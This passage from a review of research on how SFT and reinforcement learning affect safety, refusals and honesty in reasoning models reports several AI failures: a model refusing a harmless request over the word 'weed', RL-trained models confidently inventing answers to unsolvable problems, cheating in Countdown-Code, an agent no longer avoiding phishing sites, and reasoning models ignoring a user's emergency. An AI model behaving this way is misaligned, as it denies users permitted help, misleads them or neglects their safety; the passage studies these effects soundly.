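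Staying close to the reference model is harder with a penalty alone. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. Reinforcement learning moved models less than SFT did for the same gain. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between this distance and forgetting. In most of its experiments, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference.

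They attribute the protection instead to training on the model's own current answers. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow precise instructions, SFT on a larger model's answers lowered its average on other tests by 27.8 points, while GRPO lowered it by 3.4. SFT did little or no damage when the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each epoch. These averages combine two safety tests with tests of mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how much of the model's refusal behaviour remained.

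**Adding a safety reward** lets the model learn from its own safe answers. *Beyond SFT* (2025) applies reinforcement learning for safety to reasoning models and reports better safety than any of the SFT methods it tested. The GPQA score was 49.24 before safety training, 49.68 after reinforcement learning and 47.54 after SFT on STAR-1. The gap between the two methods is only about four of the test's 198 questions. *SAVeR²* (2026) combines a short round of SFT on safety reasoning with reinforcement learning on prompts of moderate difficulty, using several checkable safety rewards.

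**Tuning for safety last** has the widest range of costs:

| Remedy | Model trained | Effect on safety | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples mixed into SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful answers 80.2% → 4.9% | None on MATH-500 or GPQA |
| GRPO in place of SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not reported separately | 6.8 points less gain in instruction-following |
| Safety reward | Reasoning models | Better than the SFT methods tested | None on GPQA |
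| DirectRefusal last | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | 30.9 points of reasoning |
| SafeChain last | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% | 7.1 points of reasoning |

These rows use different models, tests and safety data, so they don't prove that mixing is better than tuning last. Safety tuning on STAR-1 lowered GPQA scores by less than two points even when it came last, which suggests that example quality matters at least as much as timing. Training one model on the same examples in both orders would separate the two effects. For a group already running SFT, mixing is the easiest option to try first. A group that downloads a finished reasoning model can't do this without repeating the earlier training, so it would need a safety reward or a small adapter.

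Reasoning scores also don't measure whether a model refuses too much. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained on STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

### Honesty and other good conduct

A model can keep refusing harmful requests but become less likely to say that it doesn't know something. RLVR can directly train a model not to say so. If every training problem has an answer, replying that there isn't one never earns a reward, and GRPO discourages that reply as much as a wrong guess.

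In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Reinforcement learning could cut the models' refusal rate by more than 80%, and they confidently invented answers instead. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely recovered the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. SFT can also make models decline less often. Tu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning almost stopped leaving factual questions unanswered.

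Refusal tests would also miss the cheating in Countdown-Code or a loss of caution in an agent. Shao, Ren and colleagues found that a computer-using agent avoided phishing websites before it trained on tasks generated to match its abilities, but no longer recognised the danger afterwards.

*MortalMATH* (2026) tests how models respond when a user asks for help with a mathematics problem while describing a life-threatening emergency. Specialised reasoning models often continued with the mathematics, while general models such as Llama-3.1 more often addressed the emergency. The paper suggests RLVR as a possible cause, but it can't establish this because it compares finished models with different training histories. Its main measure also counts any response without a boxed answer as declining the mathematics, so it could overstate how often general models decline if they solve the problem without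 using a box.
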